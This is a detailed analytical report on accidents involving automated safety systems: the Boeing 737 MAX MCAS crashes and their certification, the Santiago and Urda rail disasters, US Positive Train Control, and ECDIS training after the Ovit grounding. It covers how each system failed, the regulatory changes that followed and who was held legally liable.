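The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

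On 29 October 2018 the next crew took off from Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it with the switches on the control wheel, but they did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA described the effects of a false reading in an emergency directive and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The captain only partly corrected the first activation. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew apparently used the cutout switches. They had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

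About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief inputs from the electric switches, so the crew had probably turned the power back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian crew followed an important part of the directive, but the aircraft was already flying fast and far out of trim, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn. JATR recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on using the electric switches to bring the stabiliser back before cutting off its power.

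### How the assumed reaction determined the design

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its effects, and regulators require severe failures to be rarer than mild ones. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, trim the aircraft back immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

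The table shows how the rating would change with a different assumption about the crew. The frequencies are the limits regulators commonly use for each level.

| Assumed response to a false activation | Rating | Maximum frequency of the failure | Is one sensor enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew corrects it fully within seconds, every time | Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours | Possibly |
| The crew responds late or only partly, and struggles to control the aircraft | Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours | Only if false readings are this rare |
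| The crew does not recover | Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours | No, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe |

Under the assumption in the last row, Boeing would have needed a design that compared both sensors, like the one it built after the accidents.

Boeing used the "hazardous" rating for flight outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. But it multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability that the aircraft would be flying outside the normal range, which it took to be one in a thousand. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could then meet a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

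The four seconds also came from flight testing. Under FAA guidance, test pilots waited before correcting a failure, often allowing one second to recognise it and three more to react. The delay keeps test pilots who know a failure is coming from responding unrealistically fast. Manufacturers then used the same figures to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. JATR found no studies that supported the figures, and traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

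Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. That conclusion is wrong if the crew corrects only part of each movement. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back 1.5, the stabiliser is three degrees out of position after three rounds, more than a single activation can cause.

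### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested false MCAS activations with pilots in a simulator, but it only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor behind the activation. On the accident flights, the same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, some of which pointed to other checklists, while the test pilots had only one.

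JATR added that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline pilots. The panel also tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it didn't reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser. The assumption had some basis, since the procedure for a runaway works whatever the cause and pilots were supposed to know it by heart. The first Lion Air crew did bring their aircraft home, but they went through several activations before using the cutout switches. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway, whereas MCAS stopped and started.

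Differences in training are a better argument, since American airlines require new pilots to have much more flying experience than many foreign airlines do. But Boeing sold the MAX around the world, so an assumption used to certify it had to hold for the pilots who would fly it. The NTSB stressed that it had examined the assumptions in its report, not the crews' actions.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

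American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check, on the FAA's behalf, that a design meets the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate this way because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator can't easily match. JATR found that the FAA had too few people and too little information to supervise the delegated work, though it did not object to delegation itself.

The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans for the MAX, and later added more. It first kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too. The unit had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, to oversee five families of Boeing aircraft. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and internal procedures that discouraged them from contacting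 FAA engineers directly.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing had scattered the details across many documents. Boeing designed the system for high speeds and extended it to low speeds in 2016, but did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. Its engineers also did not see MCAS as new, since a military tanker already had a version of it.

Another gap in the certification rules was that they did not require Boeing to assess how the angle-of-attack sensors could affect MCAS. Because the MAX was a variant of an existing aircraft, Boeing had to assess only what it had changed and whatever those changes affected. The sensors were unchanged, and MCAS did not affect them.

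Judging in hindsight, JATR believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood this, they would probably have required a separate analysis, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's control column.

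### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

A draft of the pilots' manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended the system to low speeds. The company had no formal process to make sure that specialists in operations, training and human behaviour agreed.

Leaving background systems out of a manual can be reasonable, since pilots don't operate them and already have a lot to learn. But Boeing also had a commercial motive. It wanted pilots of the earlier 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The FAA board that decided on the training did not fully understand MCAS, so it could not judge whether pilots needed to practise dealing with it.

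The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

### The redesign and the return to service

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause 15 crashes over 30 years (Tyree, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit*). It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, then grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second accident. JATR recommended that the FAA consider accepting less risk in the period after a fatal accident.

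In November 2020 the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues, and the new software deals with both:

- MCAS compares the two sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
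- It can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone.

The last change matters most for the assumption about reaction time, because it lets a pilot who reacts slowly keep control of the aircraft. The FAA also required all MAX pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft, and to practise the runaway stabiliser procedure as part of that training.

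Other regulators had usually relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the JATR report a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the MAX independently and kept it grounded until January 2021. EASA also explicitly allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake, to keep it from distracting them.

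### The 2020 law and later rules

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. In slides on the Act, the FAA (2021) reported that it was only starting to review the research on response times to alerts.

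Congress also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew. The 737's older system does not meet this standard. Boeing had argued that giving the MAX different alerts would confuse pilots who also flew earlier 737s. JATR noted that some MAX pilots and airlines, including the Ethiopian first officer, had never flown an earlier 737.

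Boeing missed the deadline for two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress exempted them despite opposition from victims' families. In return, Congress required Boeing to add a third, calculated angle-of-attack reading and a way to silence false stall warnings. Operators must fit both to existing aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

Two broader FAA rules followed in 2024, and both were in force in late 2026. *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires manufacturers to have an organised process for finding and reducing risks. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updates the rules for judging failures. An advisory group had recommended the core of this update in 2001, and Europe adopted it in 2003. In 2019 JATR complained that the delay let American manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

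The second rule would probably not have prevented the MAX accidents. It deals mainly with hidden failures that become dangerous when combined with another failure, whereas the MCAS accidents started with one faulty sensor that set off alarms immediately. The guidance published with the rule tells manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, but none of the main changes sets a reaction time for pilots or prescribes how to test one.

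### What is still missing

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess existing aircraft, accounting for every alert that a failure could trigger. It also asked for a validated method of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help a crew decide which of several alerts to deal with first. None of the seven appears on the FAA's list of NTSB recommendations addressed by the 2024 safety assessment rule.

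The manufacturers have done some of this work themselves. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), reviews the recommendations made after the accidents. GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and, a year later, a guide to choosing representative pilots, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Both address weaknesses in Boeing's tests, but they are industry guidance rather than law, and the companies that use them have an interest in the results.

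No published study appears to have measured how quickly airline pilots respond to a stabiliser fault since the new training began. Regulators have better evidence on whether pilots obey TCAS, but false MCAS activations should now be very rare, so researchers will have to measure the response in a simulator, with ordinary crews who don't know that a fault is coming.

### Who was held liable

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day, it filed an agreement to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal as contrary to the public interest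 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

In May 2025 the two sides agreed that the department would drop the case and Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Some of the victims' families objected. O'Connor found their arguments compelling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but concluded that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. He dismissed the case in November 2025.

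The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It found that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no power to review the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the accidents, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

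Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA over training. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. A conviction could have made him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions that many engineers and managers had made. The acquittal prevented that but left no individual criminally liable.

Boeing accepted liability to the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims in 2021, so trials in those cases concern only the amount of damages. In mid-2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. An appeals court ruled that investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems had not met the standards for suing as a group, as Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing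 Investor Case* reports.

The Southwest pilots' union is also suing Boeing for wages pilots lost when the airline cut their hours during the MAX grounding. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Boeing's appeal in that case.

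## Train protection that is switched off or fails: Santiago de Compostela and the United States

On 24 July 2013 an express train derailed on a curve just outside Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, killing 80 people. The speed limit was 80 km/h and the train was doing 179. It carried equipment designed to brake a speeding train automatically, but the operator had switched it off 13 months earlier because it caused delays.

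At Santiago the automatic system was off and the driver had to manage without it, whereas the 737 MAX crashed because an automated system acted when it should not have. Any railway with automatic protection needs rules on whether trains may run without it, how fast, and who has to check that it is safe. In the United States, federal regulations set speed limits for this situation. In Spain, the courts took more than a decade to decide whether anyone at the infrastructure company had committed a crime by not assessing the risk.

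### How a train brakes itself

A fast train often needs more distance to slow down than its driver can see. With automatic train protection, an onboard computer receives the signals and speed limits for the next stretch of line, often from transponders between the rails called balises. It uses this information to calculate a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still slow down in time. If the train exceeds that speed, the equipment warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not respond.

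The distance a train needs to slow from speed v₁ to speed v₂ at a steady deceleration a is:

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a

Suppose a train travelling at 200 km/h (55.6 metres a second) has to slow to 80 km/h (22.2 metres a second) for a curve. If braking reduces its speed by 0.6 metres a second every second, it needs about 2,160 metres to slow down. Allowing five seconds for the driver to respond to a warning and the brakes to take hold adds about 280 metres, so the warning has to come roughly 2.4 km before the curve. To reach 80 km/h in time, the train must have slowed to 148 km/h with 1,000 metres to go and 119 km/h with 500. If it is still travelling at 200 km/h at 500 metres and the driver brakes only then, it will enter the curve at about 180 km/h.

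Spain had three systems in use, and they differ in how much they check:

| System | How the train gets its information | What makes it brake |
|---|---|---|
| ASFA, an older Spanish system | Balises, mostly at signals | Mainly a driver who does not acknowledge a warning signal or who passes a red one |
| ERTMS, the European standard | Balises or radio | A train that exceeds a speed limit or its braking curve |
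| LZB, a German system on the Madrid–Seville line | A cable laid along the track | A train that exceeds a speed limit or its braking curve |

### A month's permission that lasted a year

The high-speed line from Ourense to Santiago opened in December 2011 with ERTMS, but the trackside equipment ended a few kilometres before the curve in the Angrois district, where the new line meets older track near the station. Past the end of that equipment, trains had only ASFA, and the curve had no ASFA balise to check their speed. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* reports that contractors had identified the curve as a possible derailment risk and recommended covering it with ERTMS as well.

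Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, describes a separate problem with the trains. The onboard ERTMS of the Class 730 trains overloaded its memory and failed to read the first balises on the line. Trains stopped for no reason, and on some stretches they had to run up to 25 km/h below the line speed. In June 2012 the operator, Renfe, went back to using ASFA alone, with approval from Adif, the state company that manages the track. The approval was initially for one month, but the onboard ERTMS was still off when the train derailed in July 2013. By comparison, European airlines may usually fly with a broken TCAS for no more than ten days.

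Engineers at Ineco, a public engineering company, had advised against running these trains without ERTMS during trials in 2010 and 2011. Nobody assessed the risk at the curve before the switch to ASFA.

This left the driver, Francisco Garzón, to work out where to brake from his knowledge of the route, a table of speed limits and the signs beside the track. The signals were green, so ASFA did not warn him. Shortly before the curve, he took a call from the guard about passengers who wanted to get off at Pontedeume, a station further on. According to the judgment, quoted in Crónica Económica, the call was not urgent, and Garzón lost track of where he was and missed signs that would have shown him. At 200 km/h a train covers 2.4 km in about 44 seconds, so a fairly short distraction was enough for him to miss the braking point.

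César Mariñas Dávila, a court expert, said ERTMS would have prevented the accident if it had been active as far as kilometre 88, past the curve at about kilometre 84. That would have required extending the trackside equipment as well as leaving the onboard equipment on. Two experts from Cédex, a public research centre, went further, saying that disconnecting ERTMS raised the risk "a millionfold" and that the system would have stopped the train in time. Even without an extension, the onboard equipment would probably have helped, because a driver normally has to acknowledge the change from ERTMS to another system. This would have reminded Garzón where he was just as he needed to start braking. But a reminder is much weaker protection than an automatic brake, and this difference became important in court.

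### Did Adif have to assess the risk again?

In July 2024 a judge in Santiago, Elena Fernández Currás, convicted Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former director of traffic safety, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. She held that both men had unlawfully increased a risk they had a duty to prevent. *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024) quotes her finding that they had "breached the duty of care imposed on them by their duties". *Former rail safety director pleads innocence in trial of 2013 train crash* (2022) reports that Cortabitarte had denied responsibility at the trial and blamed the driver.

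On 23 January 2026 the provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte, with two of the three judges voting in favour. It upheld Garzón's sentence for 79 counts of manslaughter and 143 of causing injury (Bustos, *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, 2026). Prosecutors had begun the trial seeking the same punishment for both men, but at the last moment they supported Cortabitarte's acquittal (Praza Pública, *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois*, 2026).

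Bustos sets out the majority's three reasons. The first was that no Spanish or European rule at the time clearly required another risk study. Adif had followed the standard procedure of turning off the onboard ERTMS and keeping ASFA, and the rules then accepted that the remaining risk lay with the driver. The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, replied that European technical standards did require a risk evaluation before the line opened. Cortabitarte had signed the safety certificate on 7 December 2011 without verifying that the line complied with those standards.

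European Regulation 352/2009 requires a railway company to assess the risk of any "significant" change. It had applied to significant technical changes to vehicles since July 2010, and to all significant changes, including operational ones, from 1 July 2012, only days after the switch to ASFA. However, the company proposing a change initially decides whether it is significant, so a company that regards ASFA as an acceptable substitute for ERTMS can conclude that no risk assessment is needed. This is a weakness in the rule, because deciding whether a change is significant requires some analysis of the risk.

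The majority's second reason was causation. Spanish criminal law requires near-certainty that the missing study would have led Adif to restore the protection and that this would have prevented the accident, and the defence raised enough doubt about both. This seems sound as criminal law, since a study might have recommended only a new sign. But it is awkward for safety, because nobody can prove what a study that was never done would have recommended. A manager who never orders a study is therefore harder to convict than one who orders it and ignores it.

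Third, the majority wanted to judge the decisions by what people knew in 2011. This is their weakest argument, because the contractors and Ineco's engineers gave their warnings before the accident. Metropolitano's *Víctimas y abogado del maquinista coinciden* reports that a victims' group and Garzón's lawyer, who were usually on opposite sides, both argued that the missing risk analysis was central to the case.

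The acquittal settles only whether Cortabitarte committed a crime. A regulator could still require a new assessment whenever a company turns off protection. There is a good case for doing so, because the original approval of a line assumes certain equipment, and nobody has shown that the line is safe enough without it.

### The only person convicted

Garzón's conviction is final. In September 2026 the court began to enforce the judgment and gave QBE, Renfe's insurer, a month to pay the outstanding compensation (El Salto, 2026, *El Tribunal de Instancia de Santiago comienza la ejecución de la sentencia*). That month the judge who had convicted Garzón supported a partial pardon, citing "justice and equity" and repeating that the curve had not been safe (Lorenzo, 2026, *La jueza que condenó al maquinista del Alvia apoya su indulto*). On 15 October the court suspended his prison sentence until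 the government decides on the pardon (González, 2026, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*).

The Spanish case comes closer than any of the aviation cases to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers, but in Spain only the driver is criminally liable, even though the courts confirmed that the line had safety defects. Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026) partly explains why. Dozens of Adif managers and engineers were suspects at some stage of the investigation, but only one stood trial. Several judges complained that Adif's structure and the railway rules were so complex and fragmented that they could not easily tell who was responsible for what. Garzón did make a serious mistake, but it was also much easier to prove than a gap between several departments.

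### What changed in Spain

Soon after the accident, Adif installed ASFA balises on the approach to the curve to brake trains that are going too fast. The transport ministry ordered similar protection at other places where the speed limit drops sharply, and restricted telephone calls to drivers. The balises were cheap and used existing equipment, which suggests that a risk assessment in 2012 could have led to effective protection without ERTMS.

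Oversight changed more slowly. The official report by the rail accident commission (CIAF), *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), attributed the derailment to excessive speed and the driver's lack of attention. CIAF belonged to the same ministry that controlled Renfe and Adif. In 2016 the European Union's rail agency criticised the investigation for lacking independence and not examining the underlying causes closely enough. Spain set up a separate rail safety agency, AESF, which began work in 2015. An independent investigation authority, AITAT, has since replaced CIAF.

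### The collision at Urda

On the morning of 28 October 2026, LZB failed on part of the Madrid–Seville line. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises AITAT's first note, which puts the start of the failure at 08:31. Trains then ran on lineside signals, and the control centre in Madrid sent drivers written instructions. At 08:53 a Renfe train with 386 people on board ran into the back of a stationary Iryo train near Urda, in the province of Toledo. AITAT estimates that the Renfe train was travelling at 160 to 200 km/h. The provisional toll was 69 dead and more than 200 injured.

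Sáiz-Pardo (2026), in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*, reports that the failure affected six trains over about 63 km. The control centre sent the Renfe train its authorisation at 08:36. The train was moving by 08:43 and had reached 236 km/h by 08:51. Another Renfe train, going the other way, averaged between 34 and 73 km/h. The driver of a second Iryo train, about 50 km away, received an order to run at normal speed and refused it as incorrect.

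AITAT has not yet determined the cause. Still, these speeds suggest that the drivers and the control centre did not share a clear rule for running without LZB. Sáiz-Pardo reports that the protocols required all traffic on that section to stop. If so, there was a rule, but it depended on controllers applying it correctly during a disruption and on drivers being confident enough to refuse an order that broke it.

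Investigators at CIAF had already warned of this weakness in 2024, after a similar incident. They called the controllers a barrier "liable to fail" and asked for technical safeguards, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026). As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the near-collision over Japan, a less serious event had revealed the problem well before the major accident.

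The response was hurried. On 1 November Renfe ordered its drivers to keep to 40 km/h if LZB fails (RTVE, *Renfe envía una consigna obligatoria a sus maquinistas para limitar la velocidad*, 2026). Six days later, El Español's *Renfe aún no ha aplicado las nuevas consignas para los maquinistas* (2026) reported that the order was not final and had not come into force. On 17 November AESF set out three measures of its own for drivers, control centres and operators (Cuéllar del Rey, *Estos son los nuevos protocolos de seguridad ferroviario ante un fallo*, 2026).

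A limit of 40 km/h would greatly shorten stopping distances. With the same braking as in the earlier example, a train stops in about 100 metres from 40 km/h but needs about 3.6 km from 236 km/h. At the lower speed, a driver can usually stop for an obstacle in sight, even if the control centre has made a mistake. But a 60 km stretch would take an hour and a half, and the delay will put the operator under pressure to raise the limit or make exceptions.

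### Positive Train Control

American railways call their version Positive Train Control (PTC). Congress made it compulsory after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008 and ran head-on into a freight train, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. The board had been recommending automatic protection since 1970, and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had used such a system on parts of its line between Boston and Washington since 2000.

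The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law about a month after the collision. It applies to main lines with regular passenger trains and to the large freight railways' main lines that carry certain very toxic cargoes. The Act does not prescribe a technology. It lists four things the system must be designed to prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a section of track where people are working
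- trains running through a switch in the wrong position

The second item would have covered the curve at Santiago. An American railway also needs approval from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to remove PTC or make major changes to it, so it could not have done what Renfe and Adif agreed between themselves to do in 2012.

In its analysis for the 2010 rules, the FRA estimated that PTC would cost roughly 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. Railways also had to develop equipment that would work on one another's tracks, and to obtain radio frequencies for it. Congress moved the deadline from the end of 2015 to the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, 12 years after the Chatsworth collision, the FRA announced that PTC was in operation on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of line that required it.

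Several accidents happened in the meantime that PTC would have prevented. The one most like Santiago was at DuPont, in Washington State, on 18 December 2017. An Amtrak train on its first day of service over a new route entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. PTC was not yet working on the line. The driver had missed the place to brake, but the NTSB mainly faulted the local transit authority that owned the track for not providing an effective safeguard for a dangerous curve without PTC. The NTSB investigates causes and does not decide guilt. Unlike the court in A Coruña, it did not need near-certainty about what a risk assessment would have led to, so it could make the missing safeguard its central finding.

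### When PTC fails on the way

Federal regulations let a train continue at reduced speed if its PTC fails after departure. The speed limit depends on whether the line has signals and whether the dispatcher has set up an absolute block, a stretch of track ahead kept clear of other trains.

| Stage | Line with signals | Line without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is an absolute block | 40 mph, obeying the signals | Restricted speed |
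| After there is an absolute block | 59 mph for passenger trains, 49 mph for freight | 30 mph for passenger trains and very toxic cargo, 40 mph for other freight |

Restricted speed means slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, and never above 20 mph. If the line has a separate system that shows signals in the cab and enforces them automatically, the limit with an absolute block is 79 mph. Unless the equipment reports the failure automatically, the crew must report it at the first point where they can. The railway must find the cause and repair the fault without undue delay.

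Like the NRC's 1979 conditions for stopping emergency cooling, the regulation gives the operator fixed numbers to check. Under these limits, the Renfe train at Urda would have been limited to 40 mph (64 km/h), because the Iryo train was standing on the track ahead and the dispatcher could not have cleared an absolute block beyond it. Even if the dispatcher had wrongly believed that the track was clear, the limit would have been 59 mph (95 km/h), and an order to run at normal speed would have broken a rule that the driver also knew. A driver can refuse such an order more easily by pointing to a written speed limit.

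Since 2021 the FRA has required railways to report on PTC twice a year. They must count how often the system failed to start, malfunctioned or was cut out by crews, along with the number of trips, so that the FRA can calculate rates. They also count how often PTC braked a train as intended. This is better information than aviation regulators have on RAs, because it comes from the whole industry in one format. However, it mainly measures the equipment and does not show whether crews keep to the lower speeds after a failure.

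PTC also has limits when it works. On 2 March 2024 a Norfolk Southern freight train ran into the back of a stationary one in Lower Saucon Township, Pennsylvania, and a third train then hit the derailed wagons, but nobody died. PTC was switched on, but the moving train had permission to enter an occupied section at restricted speed. The system can hold a train to 20 mph there, but it does not track exactly where the train ahead ends, so the crew have to judge whether they can stop in time.

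## Electronic charts on ships: training officers after the equipment becomes compulsory

On 18 September 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a charted shoal in the Dover Strait, while following a route that led across it. The crew had planned the route on an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which had a function for checking routes against charted dangers. The master and all the deck officers had taken a general course on ECDIS and another on the ship's model.

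Since 2012, international rules have gradually made electronic chart systems (ECDIS) compulsory on most large ships. ECDIS only gives warnings, so the officer on watch always decides what to do. But the warnings depend on values that officers enter. An officer can also disable much of the protection from a menu, whereas Renfe needed Adif's approval to switch off train protection at Santiago.

### What the equipment does

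ECDIS continuously shows the ship's position on a digital chart, whereas an officer using a paper chart has to work out the position and plot it by hand. To plan a voyage, an officer marks a series of points on the screen, and the route check lists charted dangers within a chosen distance of the line between them. During the voyage, ECDIS scans a zone ahead of the ship and raises an alarm if the zone reaches water that is too shallow.

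The officer defines "too shallow" by entering a depth called the safety contour. Charts have lines only at certain depths, so if none matches the chosen depth, ECDIS uses the next deeper one. If nobody enters a value, ECDIS uses 30 metres, under the standard set by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

The Ovit's hull reached 7.9 metres below the surface. A moving ship also sinks a little deeper, an effect called squat, for which the calculation allowed 1 metre. The company's formula gave:

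safety contour = 1.5 × (7.9 + 1.0) = 13.35 metres

Suppose the chart has lines at 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and ignore the tide.

| Value entered | Line used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | No alarm for a shoal 6 metres deep, where the ship would run aground |
| 13.35 m | 20 m | An alarm for the shoal, but also for water 14 to 20 metres deep, where the ship is safe |
| 30 m | 30 m | Alarms for water 20 to 30 metres deep as well, more than twice what the ship needs |

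Even the correct value produces some false alarms, because the chart has no line between 10 and 20 metres. Officers who hear many false alarms have a reason to ignore them or turn off the sound.

### Compulsory equipment, optional courses

According to IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*, IMO adopted standards for electronic charts in the 1990s, accepted ECDIS in place of paper charts in 2000 and voted in 2009 to make it compulsory. The requirement applies to ships on international voyages and depends on their gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume.

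| Type of ship | Gross tonnage | New ships built from | Existing ships, at first survey from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 500 or more | July 2012 | July 2014 |
| Tanker | 3,000 or more | July 2012 | July 2015 |
| Other cargo | 50,000 or more | July 2013 | July 2016 |
| Other cargo | 20,000 to 50,000 | July 2013 | July 2017 |
| Other cargo | 10,000 to 20,000 | July 2013 | July 2018 |
| Other cargo | 3,000 to 10,000 | July 2014 | No requirement |

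Professional Mariner's *Industry prepares for new global ECDIS standards, training requirement* reports an estimate that about 250,000 mariners would need training. They had to take a general course of about 40 hours, which covers what any ECDIS does. They also had to become familiar with the equipment on their own ship, but the rules for this were looser. An industry group organised by The Nautical Institute, a professional body, concluded that IMO's rules covered only "generic training" and "familiarisation" and did not mention "type-specific" training, meaning a course on one manufacturer's model.

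Countries therefore set their own requirements. Ireland requires both kinds of training where ECDIS is the main means of navigation, according to Maritime Education and Training Ireland. Solent University's *STCW Manila Amendments* explains that since 2017 a British certificate has been valid on ships with ECDIS only if the officer has taken the general course. British guidance also calls for type-specific training, but Malta, where the Ovit was registered, had set no training standard for crews who navigated only by ECDIS.

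The difference matters because more than 30 manufacturers were making ECDIS by 2014, each with its own menus. A ferry officer later told investigators about searching a manual for "guard zone", the area the equipment scans ahead of the ship, and not finding it because that manufacturer called it "lookahead".

### The grounding of the Ovit

The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates shipping accidents for the British government, reconstructed the voyage in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014). The master assigned the route planning to the third officer, who was on a first contract as an officer, and nobody supervised the work. The third officer checked the route by scrolling along it and zooming in, missed the bank, and ticked "no" on a checklist that asked about hazards. The master didn't check the route before the ship left Rotterdam.

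When MAIB's inspectors opened the route check after the accident, it listed a risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. The words "no alarms" also appeared lower on the page. They referred to the data coming into the system, but the ship's officers took them to mean that the route had no hazards.

The inspectors found that several other safeguards were not working either:

| Safeguard | Condition on the Ovit |
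|---|---|
| Safety contour | Still at the manufacturer's 30 metres instead of 13.35 |
| Alarm before crossing the contour | Almost certainly disabled, because someone had set the display of dangers to "never" |
| Alarm for leaving the route | Useless, because the permitted deviation was zero |
| Detailed chart | On board but not in use, with automatic selection switched off |
| Alarm sound | Not working, because nobody had configured the connection to the speaker, or someone had later changed it |

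The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30 and sat in front of the ECDIS and radar. The chart on the screen was at a scale of 1:350,000, although the ship had one at 1:45,000. Vertical bars across the display meant that details might be missing, but the chief officer did not recognise this. The lookout saw flashing white lights ahead and did not report them. MAIB calculated that the buoys marking the bank would have been visible 25 minutes before the grounding.

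At 04:11 an alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard, which monitors ships near the bank. An unsupervised trainee, who was talking to another ship, clicked "authorise", which cancelled the warning permanently. The other option, "acknowledge", would have let the alarm sound again when the ship entered the danger zone.

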